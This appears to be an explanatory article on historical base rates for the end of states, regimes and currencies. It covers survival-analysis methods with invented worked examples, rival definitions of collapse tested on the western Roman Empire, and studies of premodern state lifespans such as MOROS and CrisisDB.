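# How often states, governments and currencies have ended: historical base rates and what they imply for rich democracies

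## How a count of endings becomes a yearly risk

Scholars have counted how often states, governments and currencies end. Historians have dated the beginnings and ends of empires, political scientists have listed vanished states, discarded constitutions, coups and failed democracies, and economists have listed currencies and hyperinflations. Forecasters use these counts to calculate a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a defined group of cases over a defined time. They start from the base rate when estimating how likely a particular state, government or currency is to end within 10 or 50 years. These estimates are of particular interest for rich democracies, where endings have been rare since about 1950 and scholars disagree about whether they will stay rare.

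The method for turning a list of endings into a risk began with nineteenth-century insurers, who used it to set rates for ships and lives, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Engineers, biologists and political scientists now use versions of it.

### What can end

Anyone who counts endings must first decide what is ending. A society is a population with its institutions and way of life, and historians call it a collapse when a society quickly loses much of its complexity and does not regain it for a long time. A state is the organisation that rules a territory. A regime is the set of basic rules that determine who holds power and how it changes hands. A constitution is the written law that sets out such rules, a government is the group of leaders in office, and a currency is the unit people use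 for prices and payments.

South Africa's regime ended in 1994, but its state and currency survived. The first election open to all races ended white-minority rule that April, an interim constitution took effect, and Nelson Mandela's government replaced F. W. de Klerk's. The state kept its debts and embassies, and people went on paying in rand, as they had since 1961. A researcher counting regimes would record an ending in 1994, while one counting states or currencies would record another year of survival. The rate at which states end therefore can't be inferred from the rate for regimes, even in the same countries.

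### Hazard, survival and country-years

The hazard is the chance that something ends in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. Institutions that have already ended therefore don't count toward next year's risk. The survival curve is the share of cases still existing at each age. It starts at 100 percent and drops with every ending. The hazard and the survival curve carry the same information, so any model of lifespans written in one form can be rewritten in the other, as Stroustrup (2018) points out to biologists in *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging*.

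When the hazard is the same at every age, the estimate is a single division:

hazard = number of endings ÷ total years lived by all the cases

For countries, the denominator is counted in country-years, each of which is one country observed for one year. Carter and Signorino (2010), in *Back to the Future*, give an example in which the first event comes after six years, the second three years later and the third five years after that, and the data stop after four more years without an event. A researcher can store this as four durations or as 18 yearly records, each marked 1 if the event happened that year and 0 if it did not. Three of the 18 records are 1s, so the average yearly risk is 3 in 18, or about 17 percent. Beck, Katz and Tucker (1997), in *Beyond Ordinary Logit*, pointed out that such yearly records are durations in another form, and warned that the years of one country are not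 independent of each other. An ordinary regression on the yearly records that leaves out how long a country has already lasted implicitly assumes a constant hazard, meaning a yearly risk that does not change over time.

The last four years on that time line are a censored case. The case had not ended when the data stopped, so the researcher knows only its minimum length.

### A worked example

In an invented example of ten states, six ended, at ages 40, 60, 90, 120, 190 and 300 years. The other four still exist, at ages 100, 150, 200 and 250.

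The yearly hazard is the number of endings divided by all the years the states have lasted, including the years of those that still exist. The six states that ended lasted 800 years in total and the four survivors have lasted 700, which makes six endings in 1,500 state-years, or 0.4 percent a year. If that hazard holds at every age, the mean life is 1 ÷ 0.004, or 250 years. Averaging only the six complete lives gives 133 years, little more than half as long, because it leaves out the 700 years in which the survivors could have ended but did not.

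At a hazard of 0.4 percent a year, a state has a 0.996 probability of surviving one year. Its probability of surviving fifty is 0.996^50, or 0.82, so the 50-year risk is about 18 percent. The 10-year risk is about 4 percent. In continuous time, the survival curve is S(t) = e^(−ht), where h is the hazard and t the number of years. Relying on the mean of 133 years instead would have put the 50-year risk at 31 percent.

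Researchers can also draw the survival curve without assuming a constant hazard, using a method that the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each ending, they multiply the current share of survivors by the fraction of states under observation that survived. At age 40, nine of ten states survived, which leaves 90 percent. At 60, eight of nine survived, which leaves 80 percent. The state that still exists at age 100 then drops out of the calculation without counting as an ending, so at 120, five of six survived.

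| Age | States observed up to that age | Share surviving past it | Share if the hazard is always 0.4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 90% | 85% |
| 60 | 9 | 80% | 79% |
| 90 | 8 | 70% | 70% |
| 120 | 6 | 58% | 62% |
| 190 | 4 | 44% | 47% |
| 300 | 1 | 0% | 30% |

The two columns agree well until the last row, where the whole estimate hangs on one state.

Leaving out the survivors causes errors of this size in real data too. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. Among the companies that both appeared and disappeared within that period, half were gone after about 7 years. Including the companies that were still alive, and dividing deaths by total years lived, raises this half-life to almost 12 years.

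The study counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales, whatever the reason. The most common cause was merger or acquisition, at 45 percent, while bankruptcy and liquidation together made up 8 percent. Reading the death rate as a rate of business failure would therefore greatly overstate failure. The same mistake is possible with states, which sometimes merge by agreement. Suppose two of the six invented states had ended in voluntary unions. If the question is about the other causes, NIST recommends treating such cases as censored at the date of the union. That leaves four endings in 1,500 state-years, a hazard of 0.27 percent a year and a 50-year risk of 12 percent.

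Missing short-lived cases have the opposite effect and make the estimated risk too low. Daepp and colleagues noticed that almost no company in their database died before 1975, and they attributed this to the way the records were compiled, which left out short-lived companies. Historians face the same problem with small states that left few traces. If the list of ten had overlooked three states that lasted ten years each, the true count would be nine endings in 1,530 state-years. The hazard would rise to 0.59 percent and the mean life would fall to 170 years.

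Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. For six endings, NIST's tables give a 95 percent interval that runs from 0.459 to 2.725 times the estimated mean life. Here that is 115 to 681 years, which implies a 50-year risk of between 7 and 35 percent. The interval narrows as the number of endings rises. NIST notes that a test in which 5 of 10 parts fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. Long records of stable countries contain few endings, and where none has occurred, the data can give only an upper limit on the hazard.

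### Whether age protects

The calculation so far assumes that every state has the same yearly risk of ending, whatever its age. Lifespans are then memoryless, or exponential, so an institution 500 years old is as likely to end next year as one founded five years ago. Some real lifespans come close to this pattern. *Human life is unlimited* (2017) found that after age 110 the risk of death stopped rising with age, but it was so high that few people lived much longer.

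Below that age, a person's risk of death doubles about every eight years, according to Stroustrup, while a naked mole rat's stays nearly constant. If institutions aged as people do, a long history would be a reason for worry, but if their risk of ending fell with age, it would be reassuring.

The Weibull distribution uses one extra number, the shape k, to describe a hazard that stays constant, rises or falls with age. Its survival curve is S(t) = e^(−(t/a)^k), where a sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k equals 1, which gives the exponential curve. It rises with age when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. Changing k greatly changes a forecast even when the mean life is fixed. Each row below has a mean life of 250 years.

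| Hazard | Shape k | 50-year risk of a new state | 50-year risk of a state aged 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 18% | 18% |
| Rising | 2 | 3% | 29% |
| Falling | 0.5 | 47% | 13% |

One special case of the falling hazard is Lindy's law, the observation that the longer some things have lasted, the longer they have still to go. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from extraterrestrial technology might persist, gives it an exact form: expected remaining life = c × present age, where c is a positive constant. The hazard is then (1 + c) ÷ (c × age), so it halves each time the age doubles. With c equal to 1, a state aged 50 has an expected 50 years to come and a state aged 250 has 250. A few states that last very long pull this average up, and half of the states aged 250 would be gone within 104 years. Their 50-year risk would be 31 percent,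 well above the 50-year risk under a constant hazard of 0.4 percent a year.

Researchers have proposed reasons why a company's yearly risk of ending might fall with age, rise with age, or rise and then fall, and Daepp and colleagues review them. New firms lack experience and contacts, which would make the early years the most dangerous. But starting capital may carry a firm through its first years and leave it exposed when the money runs out. Old firms pile up rules and stale relationships, or adapt so well to one set of conditions that a change ruins them. Similar explanations could apply to new democracies and old constitutions, but alone they don't settle how the risk changes with age. For companies, the risk was roughly constant over the decades in the data. Yet a constant risk that fits sixty years of data can still be badly wrong about very old companies. At about 10 percent a year,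 a company's chance of reaching 100 would be less than 1 in 20,000, and practically no company would reach 200. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese firm with a traditional founding date of 578, lasted until 2006.

A group's hazard can fall without any single institution becoming safer. Stroustrup explains that among animals the frail die first, so the survivors are increasingly the robust ones. If half of all new states were fragile, with a constant hazard of 2 percent a year, and half were sturdy, with 0.2 percent, the group's hazard would start at 1.1 percent. After a century most of the fragile states would be gone and the group's hazard would be 0.46 percent, even though no state had changed. A state's age still helps a forecaster judge which kind it is, but surviving another decade doesn't show that it has become stronger.

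It is harder to establish how risk changes with age for political institutions. *Cliophysics* (Cherif and Barley, 2010) fitted an extended Weibull curve to the durations of political regimes in 48 African countries. In 27 of them the risk of regime change first rose and then fell, and in 11 it was high at the start, low in the middle and high again later. South Africa was in the first group, with a peak near the start. Each country's curve deserves little weight on its own, because it has three parameters and the data hold only about 300 regime spells, or about six per country. The invented states also provide too few endings. Their hazard is 0.34 percent in the first century of life, 0.43 in the second and 0.67 in the third, a rise that looks like ageing but rests on only three, two and one endings respectively. With the single ending in the third century, NIST's interval for the mean life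 runs from 27 to more than 5,900 years.

Political scientists have also rarely interpreted how risk changes over time, even when their models allow for it. Carter and Signorino found 119 articles that used the two standard techniques for letting risk vary with time, but the researchers interpreted the resulting hazard in only 7.

### The reference class

Every figure so far depends on which cases go into the count, and a country belongs to many groups at once. France is a European state, a republic, a rich democracy, a nuclear power and a country that a neighbour has occupied within living memory. Each group has its own record of endings. Philosophers call the choice between them the reference class problem. They usually raise it against the view that a probability is simply a frequency, but *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that rival accounts of probability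 also face versions of it.

Suppose that five of the ten invented states are islands: the two that ended at 190 and 300 years, and the three that still exist at 150, 200 and 250. The islands have two endings in 1,090 state-years, and the mainland states have four in 410. The 50-year risk is about 9 percent for an island, 39 percent for a mainland state, and 18 percent for all ten together. If there is some reason why the sea should protect a state, the 9 percent figure is the better one to use for an island, but it is less precise. With only two endings, the 95 percent interval for an island's mean life runs from 151 to 4,500 years.

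A researcher can also bias the rate, sometimes without noticing, by defining a class after seeing which states lasted. The island group looks safe partly because the example put the long-lived states in it. If a researcher had searched the ten states for a trait that the long-lived ones shared, the low rate would have followed from the choice of trait. A researcher can avoid this by defining the class by facts that held before the outcome. The same problem can affect "rich democracies". A democracy that breaks down may grow poorer afterwards, so a researcher who sorts countries by their wealth at the end of the period may leave that breakdown out of the count for rich democracies.

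### Endings that come together

Simply dividing endings by years lived also assumes that each ending is a separate event. Daepp and colleagues multiply the probabilities for their companies as though each company's fate were independent, although their yearly counts of company deaths rise and fall partly with the economy. Countries share shocks too. The monarchies of Russia, Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire all fell between 1917 and 1922, and the First World War contributed to each fall. A list of regimes would count these as four endings, but they are closer to one piece of evidence about how often regimes end.

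If four of the six invented states fell in a single war, the estimated hazard would still be 0.4 percent, but it would rest on at most three separate occasions. A rough correction is to read NIST's table at three endings instead of six, which widens the range for the 50-year risk from 7–35 percent to 4–44 percent. Even that understates the uncertainty, since one of the three occasions supplied most of the count. Beck and colleagues' remedy for linked yearly records does not help here, because it deals with links between years in one country, not links between countries.

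Shared shocks also make the rate depend heavily on the dates at which the data begin and end. Without the war, the same ten states would have had two endings in at least 1,500 state-years, a hazard of 0.13 percent or less and a 50-year risk of about 6 percent. A forecaster who had seen only the peaceful years could not have told from the data that the higher figure was possible. To do better, the forecaster has to estimate separately how often a war of that size comes and what share of states it brings down. The number of country-years is almost irrelevant to the first estimate, because a hundred countries observed over the same fifty years supply only fifty years of evidence about general wars.

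## What counts as a collapse, tested on the western Roman Empire

Estimating how often societies collapse requires a list of collapses, and scholars disagree about what belongs on it. The western Roman Empire is the most famous candidate. In 476 Odoacer, who led barbarian troops in Roman service, deposed the young emperor Romulus Augustulus and ruled Italy as king. Textbooks often date the end of the western empire to that year. But Latin, the Church, Roman law and the Senate survived Odoacer's takeover, and the eastern empire lasted until 1453. Whether 476 marks a collapse, and what collapsed, depends on how collapse is defined.

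### Rival definitions

The definition of collapse that later writers cite most comes from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He treats collapse as a political process, a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". A complex society has many ranks, specialised occupations and levels of control. When it loses them, central government weakens, trade shrinks, people build fewer monuments and territories break up. "Established" means that the society had held its level of complexity, or been moving toward it, for more than one or two generations, so Tainter leaves out the short-lived Carolingian Empire. "Rapid" means that the loss took no more than a few decades. He calls anything slower or milder weakness or decline. Under his definition, societies of any size can collapse, including farming villagers who become mobile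 foragers.

In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond defines collapse as a drastic fall in population or in political, economic or social complexity, or both, over a large area and for a long time. He admits that the cutoff is arbitrary. Requiring everyone to die would exclude most of the cases that scholars call collapses, while a temporary downturn like the American one of 2008, which he mentions in a later edition, is plainly too mild.

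The archaeologist Karl Butzer and the historian Georgina Endfield gave the broadest definition in 2012, describing collapse as a large-scale transformation with long-term effects on some combination of environment, population, economy, politics and ideology. Middleton (2017), in *Introducing Collapse*, objects that this definition sets no time limit and doesn't require a society to become simpler. The rise of the pyramid-building state in Egypt, the conversion of Rome to Christianity and votes for British women might all qualify as collapses.

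From his case studies in *Collapse, environment, and society* (2012), Butzer concluded that political institutions were the most fragile part of ancient states and that collapse was rarely abrupt. In Old Kingdom Egypt, which broke up after about 2180 BC, the first breakdown took a few decades, but the whole process lasted more than a century. That case meets Tainter's time limit only if a historian measures the first breakdown alone.

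Middleton applies the word "collapse" mainly to political units such as states and empires, and thinks that cultures change rather than collapse. He notes that other writers also use the word for single communities, cultures, trading systems and populations, and then compare these as if they were alike. A population can crash without bringing down a state, as when the Black Death killed perhaps half of Europe's people and the medieval kingdoms survived.

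Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, uses the word "collapse" differently in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls states and empires "Goliaths", meaning hierarchies in which one group dominates others through violence. According to Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, Kemp thinks they grew where rulers could seize stored food, monopolise weapons and prevent people from leaving. On this view, a collapse brings down the hierarchy, and the people under it may gain. Kemp does not count every fallen state as a collapse. In a guide to MOROS, his dataset of state lifespans, published by his research centre, CSER, he separates mere loss of independence from cases where a large territory lost much of its population and capital for a long time.

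Other archaeologists doubt that the word "collapse" is useful at all. *Why We Question Collapse and Study Human Resilience* (Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, 2010) introduces *Questioning Collapse*, a set of essays whose contributors argue that most of the famous "collapsed" societies adapted and continued. Yoffee had earlier pointed to Mesopotamia, where many states and empires rose and fell while scribes went on writing cuneiform, possibly into the third century AD. According to *The human experience of social transformation*, some archaeologists now prefer the term "reorganization" for cases where a culture's traditions ended but its people stayed.

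### What the west lost, and when

The Roman Empire split permanently into western and eastern halves in 395. Vandals, Alans and Sueves crossed the Rhine around the end of 406, and imperial rule in Britain ended about 410. Surviving lists of army units suggest that nearly half of the western field regiments of 395 had been lost by about 420. In 439 the Vandals took Carthage, and with it some of the west's richest tax provinces. In a law of 444, the government admitted that taxes no longer covered food and clothing for the existing army, let alone new recruits. By 476, the usual end date, the emperor controlled little beyond Italy. Some historians prefer 480, because Constantinople recognised an exiled western emperor, Julius Nepos, until his murder that year.

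The city of Rome shrank over a longer period. Historians have only rough population figures, based partly on records of food rations. The city may have had more than half a million people around 400 and perhaps 100,000 around 500. After the eastern emperor Justinian's war to reconquer Italy (535–554), it had a few tens of thousands. Much of the decline therefore followed the deposition of the last western emperor, and an army fighting to restore Roman rule caused some of the worst damage.

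Trade and building declined faster in some places than in others. In Britain, coins, wheel-made pottery and mortared stone buildings nearly disappeared within a generation or two of 410. Around the Mediterranean, merchants still shipped African pottery in the sixth century, though in falling quantities. Builders in Ravenna completed the large church of San Vitale in the 540s, while in much of the west new buildings were smaller and more often of wood.

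Other institutions changed little in 476. Odoacer kept the Senate and the tax officials, and the west continued to have consuls until 534. The Visigothic king Alaric II issued a digest of Roman law for his Roman subjects in 506. Bishops continued to run much of town life, and spoken Latin slowly turned into French, Spanish and Italian.

### How the definitions date it

Western Rome is one of Tainter's three main cases, but its collapse took 81 years if measured from the division of 395 to the deposition of 476, longer than the few decades his definition allows. It fits the definition if the collapse began with the loss of Carthage, 37 years before the end, or if each province counts separately. *How Civilizations Fall*, an essay that offers a rival theory, also objects that many of Tainter's examples took centuries.

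Diamond's definition fits more easily because it allows a longer process and either kind of loss, but for the same reason it gives no clear date. Butzer and Endfield's is looser still and could also include the reorganisation of the empire under Diocletian and Constantine, who restored order around 300 after decades of civil war. Middleton concludes that the western political system collapsed in the fifth century but Roman civilisation did not. The definitions give roughly these results for the west.

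| Definition | What collapsed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tainter | The political order of the western empire | 439 to 476, if the time limit is strict |
| *Collapse* | Population and complexity across much of the west | Fifth and sixth centuries |
| Butzer and Endfield | Western society, through transformation | Any time from the third century to the seventh |
| Middleton | The western state | Fifth century |
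| Kemp, in the MOROS guide | Regions that also lost people and capital | After about 410 in Britain, mainly after 535 in Italy |
| McAnany and Yoffee | At most the western government, while society adapted | 476 |

The choice of unit affects a base rate even more than the choice of date. The Roman Empire lasted 502 years if it began in 27 BC, when Augustus became the first emperor, and ended in 476. If the eastern empire was the same state, it lasted 1,479 years, until the Ottomans captured Constantinople in 1453. If the west was a new state formed in 395, it lasted only 81 years. Tainter holds that the Byzantine Empire, as historians call the later eastern empire, never collapsed, so by his definition a state can end without collapsing.

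### A Chinese dynasty and the Classic Maya

China's Ming dynasty fell in 1644, and a list of state endings would usually include that date. The Qing, who came from beyond the northern frontier, replaced the Ming emperors but kept their ministries and civil service examinations. Middleton regards successive dynasties as in some ways different states, and notes that the Qing took about a century to assemble their full territory. But they quickly rebuilt a central government of similar complexity, so 1644 would not count as a collapse under Tainter's test. It might under Diamond's, because war, famine and disease killed many millions. That would depend on whether the population, which recovered within a few generations, had fallen for an "extended time".

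Tainter's list does include an older Chinese case, the Western Zhou (Chou in older spelling). In 771 BC northern invaders killed its last ruler and sacked his capital. Later Zhou kings were figureheads, and rival states fought until the Qin reunified China in 221 BC, after 550 years without political unity. Yet Confucius and the other founders of classical Chinese philosophy lived in that period, which is a problem for any definition of collapse that treats intellectual achievement as a sign of complexity.

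The Classic Maya of Mexico and Central America lived in dozens of independent kingdoms that shared a culture, rather than in a single state. Their rulers stopped putting up dated monuments at different times between the late eighth and early tenth centuries, and people gradually left most of the southern cities. Middleton describes a process of about two centuries, and an essay in Aeon gives three. Chichén Itzá and other northern cities flourished during this period, and millions of people still speak Mayan languages. A researcher could therefore record several dozen collapses of kingdoms, one collapse of a region, or none.

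### What happened after 168 crises

A team that includes the historian Daniel Hoyer and the complexity scientist Peter Turchin lists crises, meaning periods of serious turmoil, and records what followed, rather than listing collapses and looking for causes. The work builds on the Seshat Global History Databank, which codes facts about past societies in a standard form. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* that earlier research leaned on a few famous cases such as Rome. Their database, CrisisDB, has 168 cases from many regions, from prehistoric to post-industrial times. FJehn (2024), summarizing an earlier draft in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, says the team aimed to include most big crises from the first written records until about 1900.

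For a related dataset, Hoyer and colleagues marked 13 variables as present, absent, inferred or unknown in *Navigating Polycrisis* (2023). They include population decline, epidemics, civil war, fragmentation, conquest, the downward mobility of elites and the murder or removal of a ruler. The marks show whether a loss occurred but not how large it was, so a state that lost a tenth of its people gets the same mark as one that lost half. A researcher using them can measure severity only by counting how many of the bad outcomes occurred.

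Turchin's *End Times* (2023) gives the frequencies for an earlier version with about 100 cases. Population fell in about half of the crises, and about three-quarters led to revolution or civil war. In about 60 percent, the state ended because another state conquered it or it broke into pieces.

The full study found that the outcomes were uncorrelated, and the team concluded that there is no "typical" crisis. If the earlier frequencies hold and population loss and the end of the state are independent, about 30 percent of crises involve both, 20 percent involve neither, and half involve only one. A list of collapses that requires population loss would then share only some of its cases with a list that requires the end of a state. Tainter and Diamond could therefore count different collapses in the same history without either making a factual error.

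To turn the 60 percent figure into a base rate for states, a forecaster also needs to know how often crises begin, as with general wars. According to an article on the database from Philea (2023), an association of European foundations, all large state societies go through recurrent waves of crisis. If a state had one every 200 years, a number chosen purely for illustration, 60 percent per crisis would work out at about 0.3 percent a year. The 60 percent figure is probably too high as well, because crises that governments settled early left fewer traces and are less likely to be in the sample. The team has studied a few societies that averted disaster through reform, but nobody knows how many others there were.

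### Whether ordinary people gained

People also experience population loss and the end of a government differently. Kemp argues that collapse was usually a catastrophe for elites and often a benefit to everyone else, because it freed people from taxes and forced labour. Most written accounts come from the people with the most to lose. One of his examples is the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, a lament about the decline of Old Kingdom Egypt, which he says dwells more on poor people becoming richer than on the horrors it describes.

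Kemp looks at skeletons, since adult height depends partly on childhood diet and disease. In regions that Rome would later conquer, average height had been rising. The gains stalled as the empire expanded, and by the end of the western empire people were eight centimetres shorter than the earlier trend implied. After the empire declined, people around the Mediterranean grew taller again. Kemp sees a modern parallel in Somalia, where the central government fell in 1991. Over the following decade, he told Wismayer, maternal mortality dropped by 30 percent and extreme poverty by 20 percent.

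The height evidence is weaker than it seems. The eight centimetres are a difference from a projection over several centuries, and the earlier growth might have stopped even without Rome. Heights can also rise because many people have died, leaving more land and food for each survivor. Plague reached the Mediterranean in 541, so the taller skeletons of later generations are not proof that the fall of the state caused the improvement, or that the people who lived through it were better off. A comparison across Somalia's first decade without a government has a similar problem, because it leaves out the famine of 1992, which killed more than 200,000 people.

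Wismayer also cites Mycenaean Greece. In Kemp's account, its fall led to a cultural flowering and helped prepare the way for Athenian democracy. Armies or rebels burned the palaces around 1200 BC, and Athens became a democracy about 700 years later. According to Tainter, the number of occupied settlements dropped from 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh. He reports estimates that the population fell by 75 to 90 percent. Some people moved elsewhere, but he thinks migration explains only a small part of the loss.

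Butzer found that population decline accompanied or followed the breakdown of ancient states, and that the rulers who restored order were more likely to be authoritarian than enlightened. Egypt had about 300 years of intermittent warfare and civil strife after the Old Kingdom. *The human experience of social transformation*, which compares 18 cases from the American Southwest and the North Atlantic, found that major transformations generally made people less secure.

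None of this supports the old view that collapse ruined everyone. Middleton argues in E-International Relations that most historical collapses involved no demographic "apocalypse". Kemp accepts that the end of the western empire was hard on people who had come to depend on its markets. Some groups surely gained when tax collectors stopped coming, but the evidence does not show that people were generally better off, and it can't while studies measure only the survivors.

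### What a usable definition must specify

A usable definition of collapse specifies the unit at risk, which may be a government, a population or a whole region, and then the size of the loss. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* treats this as two choices, which variable must decline and what threshold it must fall below. The choice of variable can change whether an event counts as a collapse. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, researchers at the University of British Columbia point out that if flattened hierarchies are enough, the end of the colonial empires was a collapse. They propose measuring a society's capacity to meet its people's basic needs instead.

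The definition also needs numerical limits on speed and duration. Tainter took "rapid" to mean a few decades, whereas Butzer expected a full breakdown to take a century or more. A minimum duration is needed to exclude bad harvests and brief civil wars, and a maximum time for the loss to exclude long declines.

A collapse could be defined as a state losing more than half its tax revenue within 50 years, with no successor raising as much from the same territory for another 50. The western Roman Empire would qualify, probably from the 440s. The Ming would not, because the Qing were soon collecting comparable taxes. Without the condition about successors, the Ming would count, and so would the eastern Roman Empire in the seventh century, when Arab armies took Syria and Egypt. Few premodern states left good enough tax records for this test, so most large counts rely on the dates when states began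 and ended.

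## How long premodern states and empires lasted

Three studies have used such dates to estimate how long premodern states and empires lasted. Their averages fall between 200 and 300 years, but their findings differ on whether an old state was more likely to end than a young one.

### Three counts and their rates

The political scientist Rein Taagepera began publishing tables of the size and duration of empires in 1978. He counted as an empire any large sovereign state whose parts were not themselves sovereign. In 2011 the applied mathematician Samuel Arbesman used the tables to study 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) recounts his finding that they lasted about 220 years on average and that an empire's chance of ending hardly depended on its age. If that chance were constant, half of all empires would end within 152 years and about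 one in ten would last more than 500. Arbesman conceded that more complicated equations would describe the lifespans more precisely, according to Isegoria's blog post *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011).

Stefano Ciliberti repeated the test on 168 empires, using dates that economists had collected to study whether empires promoted trade. He counted any political entity that could enforce its laws and in which one polity ruled over others. They range from Elam and Akkad in the third millennium BC to the Third Reich. The mean lifespan is 298 years and the median is 210, very close to the 207 expected for memoryless lifespans with that mean. The standard deviation is 310 years, also close to the mean, as expected for memoryless lifespans. But more than a third of the variance comes from two entries of around 2,000 years each, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in south India. Without them the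 mean falls to 277.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by the ecologist Marten Scheffer, Kemp and others, reached a different result. It used 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 from Kemp's MOROS dataset, and checked the result on 291 from Seshat. In both datasets, a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. The average lifespan was about 200 years, according to *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), an article in the Dutch university magazine Resource.

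| Study | Cases | Mean life | Yearly risk | 50-year risk | Effect of age on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires, 3000 BC to AD 600 | 220 years | 0.45% | 20% | None |
| *The vulnerability of aging states* | 324 states, 2000 BC to AD 1800 | About 200 years | 0.5% on average | 22% if the risk were constant | Rises for 200 years, then levels off |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires, third millennium BC to twentieth century | 298 years | 0.34% | 15% | None |

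Chance could explain much of the gap between Arbesman's mean lifespan of 220 years and Ciliberti's of 298. If the risk of ending does not change with age, Arbesman's 41 endings give a 95 percent interval for the mean of 166 to 307 years, and Ciliberti's 168 endings give 258 to 349. The two ranges overlap, and together they are consistent with a 50-year risk of ending from 13 to 26 percent.

Scheffer's team left out more recent states, partly because many still exist and partly because the team thinks modern states behave differently. Leaving out the survivors shortens the average lifespan, but the effect is probably small because the data cover nearly four thousand years.

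### What a rising risk would mean for a forecast

Suppose that a state's hazard starts at zero, rises linearly to 0.9 percent a year at age 200 and stays there. These numbers are invented, but they give a mean life of about 200 years, as in MOROS. The table compares this state's risk of ending within 50 years with that of a state whose hazard is always 0.5 percent a year.

| Age of the state now | 50-year risk, constant hazard | 50-year risk, rising then level |
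|---|---|---|
| New | 22% | 5% |
| 100 years | 22% | 25% |
| 200 years or more | 22% | 36% |

New states have what the paper calls a benefit of youth, a lower risk of ending that fades over about 200 years. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes that passage, but its headline suggests that states expire at about that age. The study found instead that the risk stops rising then. Because the risk levels off, unlike a person's risk of death, a few states can last for millennia.

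Because fragile states end first, the average risk of ending could stay level even if each surviving state were steadily growing weaker. This could also explain the level risk after two centuries, and even Ciliberti's constant risk.

### How MOROS was built

To build the list in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) and a research assistant, Oscar Rousham, started with Taagepera's surveys, Seshat, a four-volume *Encyclopedia of Empire* and the Correlates of War Project, which covers states since 1815. They removed duplicates and used Seshat's entries only where these described a distinct state rather than a cultural period. Then they added 22 states, mostly Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms. The full version has more than 440 states, from Egypt's first dynasties in 3100 BC to 2021. Where historians disagreed about a date, Kemp and Rousham recorded the lowest and highest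 credible estimates.

Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that extract resources from the people of a fixed territory by coercion and impose rules on them. To decide whether an entry qualified, he asked whether it had an apparatus formally able to impose rules, and whether its authority rested on institutions or only on the ruler's charisma. It also had to rule continuously over more than one city. Finally, he considered how far experts agreed that it was a state.

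These criteria affect the lifespans on the list as well as which states are included. A realm that fell apart when its founder died may fail the charisma criterion, so that criterion tends to exclude short-lived states and makes young states look safer than they were.

Leaving out the 30 entries that Kemp rejected may bias the average in the opposite direction. He rejected them because their statehood was doubtful, or because their dates were contested or uncertain by decades. Some are societies whose political organisation archaeologists can't establish, such as the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and the Moche of Peru. But he also rejected Elam, the Papal States, the Venetian Empire and Kanem-Bornu in central Africa, all of which lasted for many centuries. Long-lived states often have uncertain start dates, so excluding entries with uncertain dates is likely to remove a larger share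 of them than of other states. If ten of the rejected entries had lasted 1,000 years each, adding them to the 324 states would raise the average from 200 years to about 224.

Kemp warns that an end date in MOROS may mark only a change of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a change of elite, as when a Chinese warlord founded a new dynasty. The 0.5 percent yearly risk therefore covers state terminations, meaning end dates recorded for any reason, so the rate of collapse must be lower.

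To deal with this, Kemp also made a stricter version, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. A third version covers the 59 empires that exceeded a million square kilometres. CSER advises researchers to run any analysis on all three versions. Scheffer's team checked whether dynasties were responsible for the result, since family lines often fail over a disputed succession. Without dynasties, the hazard still rose with age, Kemp reports in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025).

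### Why the findings on age conflict

The studies differ first in how they divide history into states. Ciliberti lists Rome as a single entry of just over a thousand years and Byzantium as another, but lists each Chinese dynasty separately. If he also divided Rome by dynasty, its first 261 years as an empire, from Augustus to the murder of Severus Alexander in AD 235, would become four entries averaging 65 years. Ciliberti argues that such choices matter little because his results are robust. He tested his findings on territory by splitting the data by period and by length of life, but neither test shows how the lifespans would change if he divided Rome or combined the Chinese dynasties.

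Kemp cites a study of 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BC and 1912 that found a power law, in which most dynasties are short-lived and a few last very long. Yet Washington State University's account of the Scheffer study reports that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years. With so few cases, the evidence for either pattern is weak. If 22 dynasties each had an expected lifespan of 100 years, and their chance of ending in any year did not depend on their age, there would be about a one in three chance that none of them passed 300.

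The lists also differ on the longest-lived states. Elam and Venice are among Ciliberti's five longest-lasting entries, but both are among the 30 that Kemp rejects. Few states last that long, so those that do provide much of the evidence about risk after the first few centuries, and dropping them makes old states look more fragile.

The omission of short-lived states could matter more. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, asks whether young states were less likely to end or whether the ones that failed early left too few traces. Historians may also treat a brief state as an uprising or an interlude, as with the eleven-year Commonwealth of England. Seshat mostly samples history every 100 years, so a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates appears only if a researcher deliberately adds it.

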